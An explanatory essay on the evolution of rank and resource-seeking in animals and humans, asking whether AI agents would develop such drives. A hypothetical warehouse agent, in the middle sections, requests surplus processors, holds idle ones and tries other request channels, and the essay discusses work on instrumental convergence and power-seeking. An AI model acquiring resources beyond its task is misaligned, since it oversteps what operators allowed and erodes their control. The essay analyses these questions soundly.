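# Status and resource-seeking drives: how they evolved, and whether artificial agents would have them

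## What is a drive for status or resources, and what would it mean for a machine to have one?

People and many other animals that live in groups compete for rank and gather resources. Hens peck one another in a settled order at the feeding trough. People pursue titles, savings and followers, often long after they have enough to live on. Natural selection explains much of this behaviour. By contrast, engineers build artificial intelligence (AI) systems and train them, largely on human writing. Companies now run some of these systems as *artificial agents*, which choose actions over many steps in pursuit of a goal. Researchers disagree about whether such agents would come to seek rank or resources too.

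Some of the disagreement arises because "a drive for status or resources" can mean several things. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) describes researchers who expect AI agents to have an incentive to seek resources and power, and others who reply that such agents need not have human-like instincts for power. Both groups could be right, because an agent with no instinct for power might still gather it to help with its task.

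### Why a behaviour evolved and what produces it now

Natural selection happens when individuals differ, their offspring inherit some of the differences, and those differences affect how many offspring each individual leaves. Over generations, the variants that leave more copies become common. An organism's *fitness* is its expected contribution of offspring or gene copies to later generations. Because this is an expected value, a well-camouflaged moth can have high fitness even if a bird happens to eat it before it reproduces.

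A behaviour has a *proximate cause*, the mechanism that produces it now, and an *ultimate cause*, the reason that mechanism spread. The proximate cause of hunger involves an emptying stomach, the hormone ghrelin and the brain regions that respond to it. The ultimate cause is that ancestors who looked for food when their reserves ran low left more descendants than those who did not. *Tinbergen's four questions* (Nesse, 2018) traces the distinction to the biologist Ernst Mayr, who later preferred "evolutionary" because "ultimate" had misleading associations. An ultimate cause is no deeper or truer than a proximate one. In 1963 Niko Tinbergen, who studied animal behaviour, divided each kind further, so that a full proximate account of hunger covers both the mechanism and how it develops in a child, and a full evolutionary account covers both the history of the trait and the advantage it gave.

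An animal does not need to know or care about the ultimate cause of what it does. *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians* retells Mayr's example of a warbler that left his porch in New Hampshire one August night to fly south. The ultimate cause of its migration was that ancestors with the same heritable behaviour had reproduced successfully. Mayr's explanation does not require the bird to have had reproduction, or anything else, as its goal.

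The animal instead has a set of stand-ins for fitness. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, calls them "vicarious selectors", a term borrowed from Donald Campbell, the founder of evolutionary epistemology. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry, so it corrects in a second a mistake that natural selection would otherwise eliminate by killing the animal. Stand-ins can also mislead, as when an animal eats a poisonous fruit because it tastes sweet. They also continue to motivate behavior that does nothing for fitness, which is why people who use contraception still want sex.

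A *drive* is a lasting disposition to pursue something for its own sake, even when it serves no further goal. Hunger is an example. An agent with a drive for status would pursue standing in a group even when that standing brought it nothing else, and an agent with a drive for resources would accumulate them even with no planned use for them.

Whether a machine could have a drive depends partly on whether wanting requires feeling, which philosophers dispute. The most widely held theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Desire* (2009), identifies a desire with a disposition to act. In a more careful version, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. Feelings usually accompany this disposition but are not essential to it. Galen Strawson instead holds that desire consists in dispositions to pleasure and displeasure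 and so requires consciousness. On his view, a machine that is not conscious could not have desires. Only the disposition to act matters for predicting what an AI agent will do, and the definition of a drive above leaves open whether a drive requires feeling.

The theory includes the words "whatever actions" to meet an objection to its simpler version, which is that a woman who stutters is disposed to stutter but does not want to. A desire leads someone to try different ways of getting what they want, which a fixed habit does not. Likewise, a program that ends every message with a request for more memory may only have a habit of asking for it.

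### Rank over others and power over outcomes

*Status* is an individual's standing in a group, shown by the deference and influence that others give it. In people it has two main sources. *Dominance* is rank gained by force or the threat of it. *Prestige* is rank that others give freely, usually for skill or knowledge they want to learn from. Zeng, Cheng and Henrich, in *Dominance in Humans*, note that lower-ranked people fear and avoid dominant individuals but admire and approach prestigious ones. One person can have both, as when followers give a respected leader the means to punish the disloyal.

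Strauss, Curley and colleagues (2022), in *The centennial of the pecking order*, report a general consensus that dominance is a property of a relationship rather than a personality trait. One animal dominates another when it consistently wins their repeated contests and the loser yields by default instead of escalating. Rank summarises an animal's position across all its relationships in the group. *Resource-holding potential* is an individual animal's ability to win a fight over a resource. It depends on such things as size and strength, so a large hen living alone has plenty of it even though she has no rank.

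*Power* is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. Social psychologists have mostly defined it more narrowly, as unequal control over resources that others value, which makes it a relation between people (*Redefining power in social psychology*). Even in this narrower sense, a person can have power or status without the other. *Single-dose testosterone administration increases men’s preference for status goods* (Nave, Nadler and colleagues, 2018) gives the examples of a political adviser who is unknown to the public but has a large say in important decisions, and a famous academic whom everyone respects but whose findings have little effect on policy.

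On the broader meaning, power need not involve anyone else. A castaway who digs a well and fills a granary can do more than before, and there is nobody on the island to outrank. Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, separate three things that writers on AI call power:

- control over resources that matter to humanity, including the ability to direct other people's decisions;
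- robustness, meaning that an agent's plan for a given goal survives surprises, as a traveller with taxi money can still reach the airport when the bus breaks down;
- usefulness for many different goals, which is what an observer can reason about without knowing what the agent is after.

The broad definition of power is closest to usefulness for many goals, which can differ from control over resources. The President of the United States controls enormous resources, but the office would hinder someone whose goal is to play professional baseball. Levinstein and Rushing think an AI with goals would predictably seek robustness, but they find it much less clear that it would seek control over what humans need. An agent that gathers power may therefore have no interest in rank, and evidence of either drive is not evidence of the other.

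### The warehouse

Suppose a company puts an AI agent in charge of a warehouse. Every night the agent works out the next day's delivery schedule, which ten processors can finish well before morning. One evening the agent requests forty. Someone who sees only the request could explain it in at least three ways.

The request may serve an *instrumental goal*, one the agent pursues only because it helps to reach another goal. For example, the agent may plan to use the extra processors over a coming holiday, when orders could triple. The request should then depend on whether the processors are useful. If the manager shows the agent that more computing cannot improve the schedule, or offers a cheaper way to cover the rush, the agent should drop the request. After the holiday, it should hand the processors back unless it foresees another use for them.

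An agent with a drive for resources would keep asking for processors even when it had no use for them. It would request them on quiet nights as well as busy ones, and hold on to idle ones after the work was done. It might accept a slightly worse schedule in exchange for more processors. If one channel for requests closed, it would try another. A drive for status would look different because status is relative. An agent with that drive would care how its allocation compared with that of the agent running the warehouse next door, and a cut to the neighbour's share would satisfy it about as well as an increase in its own.

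The agent may instead be imitating people. Human managers pad their budgets, and a great deal of their writing shows them doing it. A system that has learned from this writing may pad a request because operations managers usually do. If so, its requests should change with the role it is given and the wording of its instructions. It would ask for forty processors when told that it is an ambitious director fighting for a budget, but only ten for the same schedule when told that it is a careful night clerk. It may also never use the processors it asks for, if the writing it imitates ends with the request.

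Acquiring a surplus is, by itself, weak evidence of a drive. In *Intrinsic Power-Seeking*, Alex Turner, who led the 2021 paper on power-seeking, argues that AI agents might come to prefer power for its own sake, on top of any instrumental reasons. He predicts that such agents will be easier to steer towards power than towards other goals, and that in unfamiliar situations they will seek power with no apparent larger plan. One reader objected that a sensible agent would do the same, since it may buy a little spare computing "to be safe", much as people buy insurance, without being able to name the emergency. The reader also doubted that the distinction between intrinsic and instrumental power-seeking is very fundamental, because every agent has parts that act without weighing reasons, as a muscle does when it contracts. Turner replied, as another reader paraphrased it, that he meant the agent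 as a whole would seek power, and not as part of any wider plan.

The objection is right about the single request, and prudence can look much like a drive as long as spare capacity might be worth having. The difference shows when the agent has good reason to believe that the extra processors are useless, or that they cost more than they could ever save. A prudent agent would then stop seeking them, as a homeowner stops paying insurance premiums on a house she has sold, while an agent with a drive would still want them.

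The difference between imitating a drive and having one is also a matter of degree. If an agent acts like an acquisitive manager in every role, however the task is worded and by whatever means are available, then it has the disposition according to the action-based theory of desire. Having learned the behavior from people then no longer affects what it will do.

### How a language model becomes an agent

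Most current AI agents have a large language model at their centre. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. The network is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers usually build a language model in stages.

The first stage is *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict human-written text. A training program shows it passages, has it predict the next word or piece of a word, and adjusts its weights to make the actual continuation more likely. Nobody programs in facts or grammar, but according to Heylighen, the weights gradually come to encode the statistical regularities of human language and knowledge, including those in how people argue, boast, defer and bargain.

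A pretrained model continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions, as if it were continuing an exam paper. To make it more helpful, developers fine-tune it, which means training it further on narrower material. Much of this fine-tuning uses human preferences. People compare the model's answers, and developers adjust the weights to make the preferred kind more likely.

Developers then train many models on tasks by *reinforcement learning*, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The model might attempt thousands of programming problems while a checking program tests each solution. When a solution passes, the training program gives a reward and strengthens the steps that led to it. The reward is only a number in that program, and a model that has received a lot of it may or may not have come to pursue reward itself. Developers also use reinforcement learning in the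 earlier tuning on human preferences, where the reward comes from people's judgements. Heylighen compares the process to natural selection, since both keep what worked, but he holds that it gives AI systems only preferences and no drive of their own.

Developers normally freeze a model's weights after training, so a conversation adds to the text the model works from but doesn't change the model. To make an agent, they connect the model to tools and run it in a loop. In the warehouse, the model writes a line to request the stock count. Ordinary software reads the line, queries the database and adds the answer to the model's text. The model then writes its next line, and the loop continues until the schedule is finished. The company's written instructions, which set the agent's goal and role, are at the top of the same text. The request for forty processors would be another line, addressed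 to whatever system allocates computing.

### Four routes

Drive, instrumental goal and imitation are proximate explanations, meaning that they describe what produces the agent's behaviour now. How the agent came to be that way is a separate question, as it is with hunger, and one history can lead to more than one mechanism. For instance, training on human writing might give a model a role it can play on request, or a disposition that persists in every role it plays.

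An artificial agent might come to have a drive for status or resources, or something like one, in four main ways. One is that it might seek them as a means to its goals, whatever those are. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same means, such as resources and survival. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad credits the idea to Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom.

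Selection among AI systems could also give them such a drive, because people copy and build on some systems and abandon others. The process is *domestication* when people choose which variants to copy, as they did with dogs and wheat. In *blind selection*, variants spread because they copy themselves successfully, without anyone choosing them, as weeds and viruses do.

An agent might also learn the drives, or the appearance of them, from pretraining on text written by people who had them. The rewards used in training might produce them too, if gathering resources or getting ahead of others regularly helped the model earn reward.

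## Why do animals compete for rank and gather resources?

Animals of the same species compete for food, mates and territory, yet they seldom fight to the death. Mule deer bucks crash their antlers together furiously, but they do not attack an opponent who turns away and exposes his flank. In the 1960s the animal behaviour researcher Konrad Lorenz argued that such restraint protected the species. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, doubted that this was the whole explanation, because natural selection acts mainly on individuals. A buck that stabbed his rivals in the side would win their mates, and his sons would inherit the habit, even if it harmed the species. If restraint is common, it probably benefits the animal that shows it.

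To find out how it could, they defined an *evolutionarily stable strategy*, a way of behaving such that, once most of a population follows it, no rare alternative leaves more offspring. Biologists usually explain the idea with a simple game called Hawk–Dove, which appears in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976). Many people credit the game to the 1973 paper, but that paper used a more complicated computer simulation (Leimar and McNamara, 2023, *Game theory in biology*).

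### The Hawk–Dove game

Two evenly matched animals compete for a prize. Winning adds V to an animal's fitness, and an injury subtracts C. A hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt. A dove only displays, and it retreats if the other animal attacks. Suppose V is 50 and C is 100. The table gives the average payoff to the animal named at the left.

| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (V − C)/2 = −25 | V = 50 |
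| Dove | 0 | V/2 = 25 |

When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of gaining 50 or losing 100, so each loses 25 on average. When two doves meet, each has an even chance of winning the prize, and neither gets hurt.

In a population of doves, a single hawk would earn 50 from every contest while the doves earned 25 from each other, so hawks would spread. In a population of hawks, a single dove would earn nothing, which is better than losing 25, so doves would spread. The population settles where the two do equally well. If p is the share of hawks, the average payoffs are:

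- hawk: −25p + 50(1 − p) = 50 − 75p
- dove: 0p + 25(1 − p) = 25 − 25p

The two strategies earn the same payoff, 12.5, when p is one half. More generally, the stable share of fighters is V/C, where V is the value of the prize and C is the harm from an injury. It does not matter whether half the animals always fight or every animal fights half the time. If V is greater than C, the formula no longer applies and every animal should fight.

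In a population of only doves, each animal would earn 25, twice what it earns in the stable mixture. But that population cannot last, because the first hawk to appear in it would do better than the doves. Natural selection can therefore make animals compete even when competition leaves all of them worse off.

Maynard Smith and Price's 1973 simulation had five strategies and allowed contests to last many moves. An animal gained 60 points for winning, lost 100 for a serious injury, and lost nothing if it retreated unhurt. Hawks lost 19.5 points on average against other hawks, while a "Mouse", which fled at the first dangerous blow, gained 19.5 against a hawk because it saved time and energy. They found that the stable strategy was "Retaliator", which fights by harmless conventions until its opponent becomes dangerous and then hits back. This resembles nuclear deterrence, and Price had planned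 a book on the Cold War. Leimar and McNamara report that other researchers soon questioned the numbers behind the result, and they also think that retaliation is not the main reason animals show restraint.

They put more weight on an animal's chances of breeding after a loss. Maynard Smith and Price had already pointed out that Hawk would become the best strategy if retreating were as harmful as being injured. An animal with only one chance to breed is in roughly that position, whereas a deer that loses in October can try again the next year. When several honeybee queens emerge in one colony, at most one can inherit it, and they fight to the death even though they are probably related. Male fig wasps compete for the females inside the fig where they hatch, and they injure one another more severely in species where fewer females emerge.

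### How contests turn into ranks

Real opponents are rarely equal, and the difference between them often settles a contest before it becomes dangerous. In 1974 the biologist Geoffrey Parker analysed contests between animals that differ in resource-holding potential, or fighting ability. Suppose the weaker of two animals would win one fight in four. With the same prize and injury as before, its average result from fighting would be 0.25 × 50 − 0.75 × 100, a loss of 62.5, whereas it would lose nothing by retreating. The stronger animal would gain an average of 12.5 from the same fight. At these stakes an animal needs a better than two-in-three chance of winning to gain from fighting, so at most one of any two opponents can expect to gain. The weaker animal does better by submitting, provided it can tell that it is the weaker one.

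Parker argued that much of what animals do before a fight helps them judge which of them would win. Red deer stags roar at each other, then walk side by side, and lock antlers only if neither has given way. A weak stag cannot easily fake a strong roar. Funnel-web spiders fighting over a web first vibrate it, which reveals their relative weight, and the lighter spider leaves. Researchers have made likely losers win by gluing small lead weights to the spiders' backs. Assessment is imperfect, and serious fights are most likely between closely matched animals.

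The value of the prize also matters, and two opponents can value it differently. *So we all choose our own assessment rules* (Parker, 2019) lists each opponent's fighting ability and the value it places on the resource as the variables that may determine what they do. A hungry animal may reasonably fight for food that a slightly stronger but well-fed one would give up.

Maynard Smith and Parker found that even a difference unrelated to strength or need could settle contests. Suppose every animal fights if it reached the prize first and retreats if it came second. Each then wins half its contests without injury and averages 25 points. A lone hawk, which always fights, would average only 12.5 in that population because it would keep fighting animals that had arrived first. A lone dove, which never fights, would do no better.

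An experiment with speckled wood butterflies seemed to confirm the prediction. Males wait for females in patches of sunlight on the forest floor. An experimenter netted the owner of a patch, waited for another male to settle there, and released the first one. The new owner always won. But when owners left of their own accord, later observers found that the returning male usually took his patch back after a contest in the air. Leimar and McNamara conclude that owners tend to win mainly because they are stronger or want the place more, so the pure convention may be rare.

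Animals in a stable group meet repeatedly, recognise one another and avoid serious fights with those that have recently beaten them. According to *Social competition and selection in males and females*, this is how dominance hierarchies develop. In many species, winning or losing a contest also makes an animal more likely to get the same result in its next contest against a stranger. Leimar and McNamara describe newer models in which simulated animals form hierarchies by a process like reinforcement learning. Rank orders among trained software agents can arise in a similar way.

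Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe, a Norwegian boy, was the first person to record a hierarchy systematically. At the age of ten, he began to write down which hens in a yard pecked which. One hen could peck all the others at the feeding place, and another got pecked by all of them. He published these observations in 1922 and called the arrangement a *Hackliste*, or pecking order. If hen A pecks B and B pecks C, then A usually pecks C too. Strauss and colleagues report that this pattern is more common than expected by chance across animal species, although Schjelderup-Ebbe found some circles, in which C pecks A.

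Strength only partly explains an animal's rank. Schjelderup-Ebbe thought that luck or a moment's courage often decided which hen ranked higher, and Holme (2022), in *Universality out of order*, notes that the hens seemed to settle their ranks at their first meeting and then keep to the result. Chase and Lindquist (2016), in *The Fragility of Individual-Based Explanations of Social Hierarchies*, found that differences between individuals could not account for the hierarchies that form in small groups of hens and cichlid fish. Animals also respond to fights they only watch. High rank is therefore an unreliable guide to which animal is strongest, and a low-ranking hen might have ranked higher if her early encounters had gone differently.

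Once a rank order exists, even the lowest-ranked animals have reasons to accept it. A subordinate that gives way loses a meal but avoids an injury, and it keeps the protection of the group. It may also rise later, when those above it age or die. The dominant animal saves energy, because it can get the same food by staring at a rival instead of fighting.

### What high rank brings

High-ranking animals often eat first and have more offspring, though the advantage varies considerably. Strauss and colleagues report that systematic reviews usually find greater reproductive success among high-ranking animals. Shivani, Huchard and Lukas (2022) combined studies of many species in *The effect of dominance rank on female reproductive success in social mammals*. In *The benefits of high rank*, Lukas summarizes their finding that high-ranking females have higher reproductive success.

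In baboons, rank can have this effect in both sexes. High-ranking males father more offspring, mainly by keeping other males away from fertile females. High-ranking females resume their reproductive cycles sooner after giving birth. *Insights into the evolution of social systems and species from baboon studies* suggests that this is because they eat better and so recover more quickly the energy they spent on pregnancy. Baboons that raid crops or eat discarded human food also resume cycling sooner, which fits that explanation.

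In *A Pacific Culture among Wild Baboons*, a study of two troops in Kenya, rank accounted for about 54 per cent of the variation in males' reproductive success when the troops had ordinary hierarchies. The figure was 25 per cent in one troop after tuberculosis had killed its most aggressive males and the survivors had become unusually peaceful, but the estimates were too uncertain to establish that the difference was real. Even at the higher figure, other things, such as luck and alliances, account for nearly half of the variation.

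A correlation between rank and number of offspring could also arise because large, healthy animals both win rank and breed well. Body size does not seem to be the explanation in mountain gorillas, since *Dominance rank but not body size influences female reproductive success* found that rank had an effect and size did not. Female marmots keep a strict hierarchy, but a female's place in it did not predict how well she reproduced, according to *Social control is associated with increased reproductive skew in a wild mammal*. *The Effect of Social Rank on Reproductive Traits Depends on Rank Metric* (White, Höner and colleagues, 2026) compared two measures of rank in spotted hyenas: the number of animals above an individual, and its position adjusted for group size. The strength of the link between rank and reproduction depended on the measure and on the reproductive trait.

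### What high rank costs

The best evidence on the downsides of competing for rank comes from the baboons of Amboseli in Kenya, which researchers have followed almost daily since 1971. *Life at the Top* (Gesquiere et al., 2011) measured glucocorticoids in 4,543 samples of droppings from 125 adult males over nine years. These hormones release energy when an animal faces a challenge, but can weaken its immune system if their levels stay high for long.

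Higher-ranking males generally had lower glucocorticoid levels. The exception was the alpha, whose levels were well above those of the second-ranking male and about as high as those of males ranked ninth to fourteenth. This was true whether or not the hierarchy was stable. The alpha position itself probably raised glucocorticoids, because males who ranked first and second at different times had higher levels in their months as alpha. Alphas had 17 per cent more aggressive encounters than second-ranking males and spent 29 per cent more time guarding fertile females, and either could have caused the difference.

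Later work by the same project suggests that the cost to alphas comes from guarding females. Duke Today's *Being a Ladies' Man Comes at a Price for Alpha Male Baboons* (2025) reports that, among 204 males studied over 14 years, alphas had glucocorticoid levels 6 per cent higher than other males. Alphas also had less of a thyroid hormone that falls when an animal burns more energy than it eats. Both hormones varied with the time a male spent guarding females, but not with how often he threatened or attacked other males. A guarding male has to follow the female, so he may have to abandon food he has just dug up. The cost could be smaller in other species. *Mate-guarding constrains feeding activity but not energetic status* (Girard-Buttoz, Heistermann and colleagues, 2014) found that male long-tailed macaques fed less while guarding but did not run short of energy.

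High-ranking Amboseli males also seem to age faster and die younger. Natural selection can favour a shorter life if it comes with more offspring. A male that fathers eight young and dies at twelve has higher fitness than one that fathers three and dies at eighteen. A drive that makes an animal ill can also spread if it leads to more offspring.

Low rank has disadvantages too, and whether high- or low-ranking animals suffer more depends on the species. A comparison of ten primate species, discussed in *The Monkey Puzzle*, found no consistent relation between rank and the stress hormone cortisol. Among adult male rhesus macaques, subordinates had more cortisol and also suffered extreme aggression more often. Adolescent males had a looser hierarchy, and *Social correlates of the dominance rank and long-term cortisol levels* found no relation between rank and cortisol among them. Low-ranking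 males in the peaceful baboon troop also lacked the usual signs of stress. Harsh treatment therefore seems to harm subordinates more than low rank itself does.

Rank may also affect disease. *Social status and parasitism in male and female vertebrates* combined 62 results on females and found that dominant females carried about a third of a standard deviation more parasites. The plausible range ran from slightly fewer parasites to considerably more, so the difference could be due to chance.

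### Where hierarchies are weak

Competing for rank is worthwhile when one animal can keep something valuable from another. A few monkeys can defend a tree full of ripe fruit, but they gain little by fighting over leaves when there are more on the next branch. Ecologists call the first situation contest competition and the second scramble competition, in which animals reduce one another's share only by eating.

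Squirrel monkeys provide a good comparison because closely related species feed in fruit patches of different sizes. In Peru, the patches are large enough to be worth defending, and females have a clear rank order. In Costa Rica, the patches are so small and scattered that one monkey has often emptied a patch before another arrives. Females there rarely fight over food and have no obvious hierarchy.

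Mates can be hard to monopolise too. Male northern muriquis, large monkeys of Brazil's Atlantic forest, rarely fight, and several may wait near a fertile female while another mates with her. Males are about the same size as females and cannot easily force a female to stay with them in the treetops, so a male would gain relatively little from being able to beat other males.

Subordinates can also limit what a dominant animal takes. According to Zeng and colleagues, they may withhold something the dominant needs and cannot take by force, such as grooming or help against predators, or they may leave if they would do better in another group. Several weak animals can also combine against a strong one. A hierarchy is therefore likely to be steepest where food is easy to guard, the dominant needs nobody's help and subordinates have nowhere else to go.

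### When to leave a patch

Rank is only one way to get resources, and much of the time an animal gathers food with no rival in sight. It still has to decide when to leave one source of food for the next. As a bird eats the berries on a bush, the remaining ones become harder to find, but the next bush is some distance away. If the bird leaves too early, it spends most of its day flying, and if it stays too long, it searches an almost empty bush.

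The ecologist Eric Charnov published the solution in 1976 as the *marginal value theorem*. To get the most food per minute, a forager should leave a patch when its rate of finding food there drops to the average rate it can achieve overall, including travel time.

Suppose that a bird has eaten Gt/(t + h) berries after t minutes on a bush. G is the number of berries on the bush, and h is the time the bird takes to find half of them. If the flight between bushes takes T minutes, the bird's overall rate is

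Gt / [(t + h)(t + T)].

Dividing the numerator and denominator by t turns the denominator into t + hT/t + h + T. Since h and T are fixed, the rate is highest when t + hT/t is smallest. That happens when t equals hT/t, so the best stay is t = √(hT), where T is the travel time.

If h is 4 minutes and G is 60 berries, the bird should stay 4 minutes when the flight takes 4 minutes, and 8 minutes when the flight takes 16.

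| Minutes on each bush | Berries eaten | Berries per minute, 4-minute flight | Berries per minute, 16-minute flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 3.33 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 30 | **3.75** | 1.50 |
| 8 | 40 | 3.33 | **1.67** |
| 16 | 48 | 2.40 | 1.50 |

With the shorter flight, the bird should leave half the berries behind. With a longer flight, it should search each bush more thoroughly. G does not appear in the answer, so doubling the berries on every bush while keeping h the same would not change when the bird should leave.

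In the 1980s the biologist Alex Kacelnik tested the theorem with wild starlings feeding their young. He trained them to collect mealworms from a feeder that released each worm after a longer wait than the last. The farther the feeder was from the nest, the more worms the birds collected before flying back, and the loads were close to the predicted sizes. Foragers in other studies have often stayed in a patch somewhat longer than the theorem predicts, perhaps because moving exposes them to predators or they do not know how good the next patch will be.

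### Why some appetites fill up

The marginal value theorem concerns how to gather food quickly, not how much to gather. The amount to gather depends on how much another unit would still add to an animal's fitness and how much fitness the animal would lose by getting it.

As an animal eats more, each extra bite soon helps it less and harms it more. A bird that has eaten enough for the night gains little from another berry, and extra fat makes it slower to take off. Great tits in an English wood were heavier in the years when sparrowhawks were absent and became lighter after the hawks returned. Similarly, a body can use only so much water and must get rid of the rest. Animals whose appetite for food or water stopped at about the right point would have left more offspring than those that kept going.

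An animal that stores food does not have to carry it. A squirrel preparing for winter does not know how long the winter will last, so the value of its hundredth nut depends on the chance that it will need a hundred. The chance of needing one more nut falls slowly as the store grows, so the squirrel benefits from burying nuts long after it is full. Clark's nutcracker, a member of the crow family that lives in the mountains of western North America, buries tens of thousands of pine seeds in an autumn.

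Hoarding is also controlled separately from hunger. After a period without food, Syrian hamsters do not eat much more than usual, but they carry more food to their nests. The ethologist Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt raised red squirrels on liquid food in cages without soil, and they tried to bury the first nuts he gave them, scratching at the bare floor. The squirrels had never experienced a winter, so they could not have been planning for one. They had a drive to store food, which natural selection had favoured because stored food helped their ancestors survive winter.

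Hoarding has limits. Stored food rots, other animals steal it, and burying nuts takes time away from watching for predators. In many species, the shorter days of autumn start the behaviour and the end of the season stops it, so an animal may never need a signal that its store is full. If food kept for years and other animals couldn't steal it, hoarders would have less reason to stop.

Rank is harder to get enough of than food because it depends on how an animal compares with its rivals. A 190-kilogram stag is formidable among 170-kilogram rivals but weak among 210-kilogram ones. If the others grow larger, he has to grow too to keep his place, and selection can keep favouring bigger bodies and weapons until the disadvantages outweigh the benefits. Reaching the top does not end the competition the way a meal ends hunger, because an alpha male can still lose his position.

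An animal whose appetite has no natural limit need not compete all the time. In the Hawk–Dove game, a weaker animal has reason to hold back because it does better by walking away than by fighting when it expects to lose. It may hold back only while the odds are against it, so a subordinate that has given way for months may challenge the alpha once he is injured or old.

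## How did human status come to rest on prestige as well as force?

A hen gives way to a stronger hen because she would probably get hurt if she resisted. People sometimes give way for the same reason, but they also defer to surgeons, hunters and chess champions who don't intend to hurt them. *By Reverence, Not Fear*, a review of research on prestige and religion, reports almost no evidence of such freely given deference in other species.

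The anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White argued in *The evolution of prestige* (2001) that prestige arose because people depend heavily on learning from one another.

### Deference as payment for learning

Learning to fish on a reef by trial and error is slow and sometimes dangerous. Copying someone else is usually faster and safer, but it helps only if that person knows more. Henrich and Gil-White argue that natural selection therefore favoured learners who could identify the most successful people and copy them.

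A complicated skill takes a long time to copy. Someone learning to fish has to see how an expert reads the tide, where he throws the net and what he does when it snags, so the learner may need to stay close for months. The expert has little reason to allow this without getting something in return. According to the *information goods* theory, learners evolved a disposition to ingratiate themselves with the people they wanted to copy. They bring gifts, help with chores, listen, praise and give way in disagreements. The theory gets its name from treating knowledge as a valuable good that learners receive in exchange for deference.

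Suppose a novice catches 10 fish a week alone. An expert takes the novice out in his canoe in return for 2 fish a week, and the novice learns enough to catch 15. He keeps 13, which is 3 more than he caught alone. If five novices make the same bargain, the expert receives 10 extra fish a week. Real learners seldom give a set amount, but their help and political support can be worth as much as fish.

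Newcomers can also use deference to decide whom to copy. A boy who cannot yet judge fishing skill can see whose canoe is full of eager assistants, and copying that man will often be a good choice. Young children seem to use this kind of clue. *By Reverence, Not Fear* describes an experiment in which they were twice as likely to copy an adult whom bystanders were watching as one whom bystanders ignored.

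Once learners reward skilled people, it benefits a person to be someone others want to copy. People who practised useful skills, let others see the results and enjoyed being respected could have left more descendants than people who did not care. The theory thus explains how a drive for prestige could have evolved in a species whose ancestors already competed for dominance. The loser of a contest like those in the Hawk–Dove game yields to avoid injury, whereas a learner yields to gain something. Beating a neighbour may make him hand over his fish without convincing him that his attacker is good at fishing.

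### How prestige and dominance should differ

If prestige evolved from learning and dominance from fighting, people should behave differently towards prestigious people than towards dominant ones. The psychologist Joey Cheng reviews these differences in *Dominance, prestige, and the role of leveling in human social hierarchy* (2020).

| | Prestige | Dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Posture and manner of the high-ranking person | Friendly, generous and often modest | Expansive posture, deeper voice, signs of anger |
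| Emotions of lower-ranking people | Admiration, respect and liking | Fear and shame |
| Attention | They watch the person closely in order to learn | They watch for an attack but avoid meeting the person's eyes |
| Copying | They imitate the person and come to share their opinions | They obey, but have no special reason to imitate |

A learner often cannot tell which of an expert's habits make him successful. The best fisherman on the reef may tie an unusual knot, sing before he sets out and eat no turtle. If only the knot helps him catch fish, a novice who copies all three habits will still learn it. Cheng reports that people adopt the beliefs and practices of prestigious individuals even outside those individuals' area of expertise.

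Prestige is a rather unreliable sign of competence. *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups* found both kinds of rank in real groups, but neither was related to how much a person knew about the task at hand. This result fits poorly with the simplest version of the theory, in which learners defer to whoever knows most. It is easier to explain if people carry a reputation from one activity to another, or defer to someone because others already do.

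### Who leads a group of strangers?

Cheng, Tracy and colleagues (2013), in *Two Ways to the Top*, tested whether dominance and prestige could both bring influence within the same group. They put 191 Canadian university students into 36 same-sex groups of four to six strangers. The students imagined they had crash-landed on the moon, and each student working alone ranked 15 items, such as oxygen tanks and signal flares, by how useful they would be for survival. Each group then had 20 minutes to agree on a ranking, and every member of a group that scored well would receive five dollars.

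Afterwards the students rated one another on scales from 1 to 7. The dominance scale had statements such as "I am afraid of him/her", and the prestige scale had statements such as "I respect and admire him/her". The researchers measured each student's influence by group members' ratings, by the ratings of two outside observers who watched recordings, and by how close the group's final ranking was to the one the student had made alone. If a student had ranked the oxygen first and the group ranked it third, that item added two places to the gap between the two rankings.

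The table gives the correlations between these measures and group members' ratings. A correlation of 0 means two things are unrelated, and 1 means they rise together perfectly.

| Measure of influence | Dominance | Prestige |
|---|---|---|
| Group members' ratings | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Outside observers' ratings | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Closeness of the group's answer to the student's own | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Students whom others found intimidating therefore had influence, as did students whom others respected. The two ratings were unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01. Group members strongly liked the prestigious students but neither liked nor disliked the dominant ones, and the outside observers found the dominant ones slightly dislikeable. Both ratings still predicted influence after the researchers controlled for how much people liked each student.

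Together, dominance and prestige accounted for 84 per cent of the variation in how influential group members thought a student was, but only 12 per cent of the variation in how close the group's answer was to that student's own. The gap between the two answers averaged 38 places in total across the 15 items, and was about 4 places smaller for each extra point of either dominance or prestige.

Some of that closeness may not reflect influence, because a student with ordinary opinions would end up near the group's answer without persuading anyone. Group members also rated dominance and influence at the same time, so those who had noticed someone leading may have remembered him as more forceful. When outside observers rated dominance, its correlation with closeness to the group's answer fell to 0.11, which could be due to chance. The average dominance rating was only 2.3 out of 7, so few of these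 students could have frightened anyone much. The experiment is good evidence that forceful people can lead strangers for 20 minutes, but it did not test what happens when someone threatens violence.

To study attention, Cheng and colleagues then showed recordings of the groups to 59 other students who wore eye-tracking cameras. Each viewer watched six 20-second clips of the same three people and imagined being in the room with them. Viewers looked more at people they rated as dominant and also at people they rated as prestigious. Over the two minutes of video, they looked at a person about 2.1 seconds longer for each extra point of dominance and about 1.9 seconds longer for each extra point of prestige.

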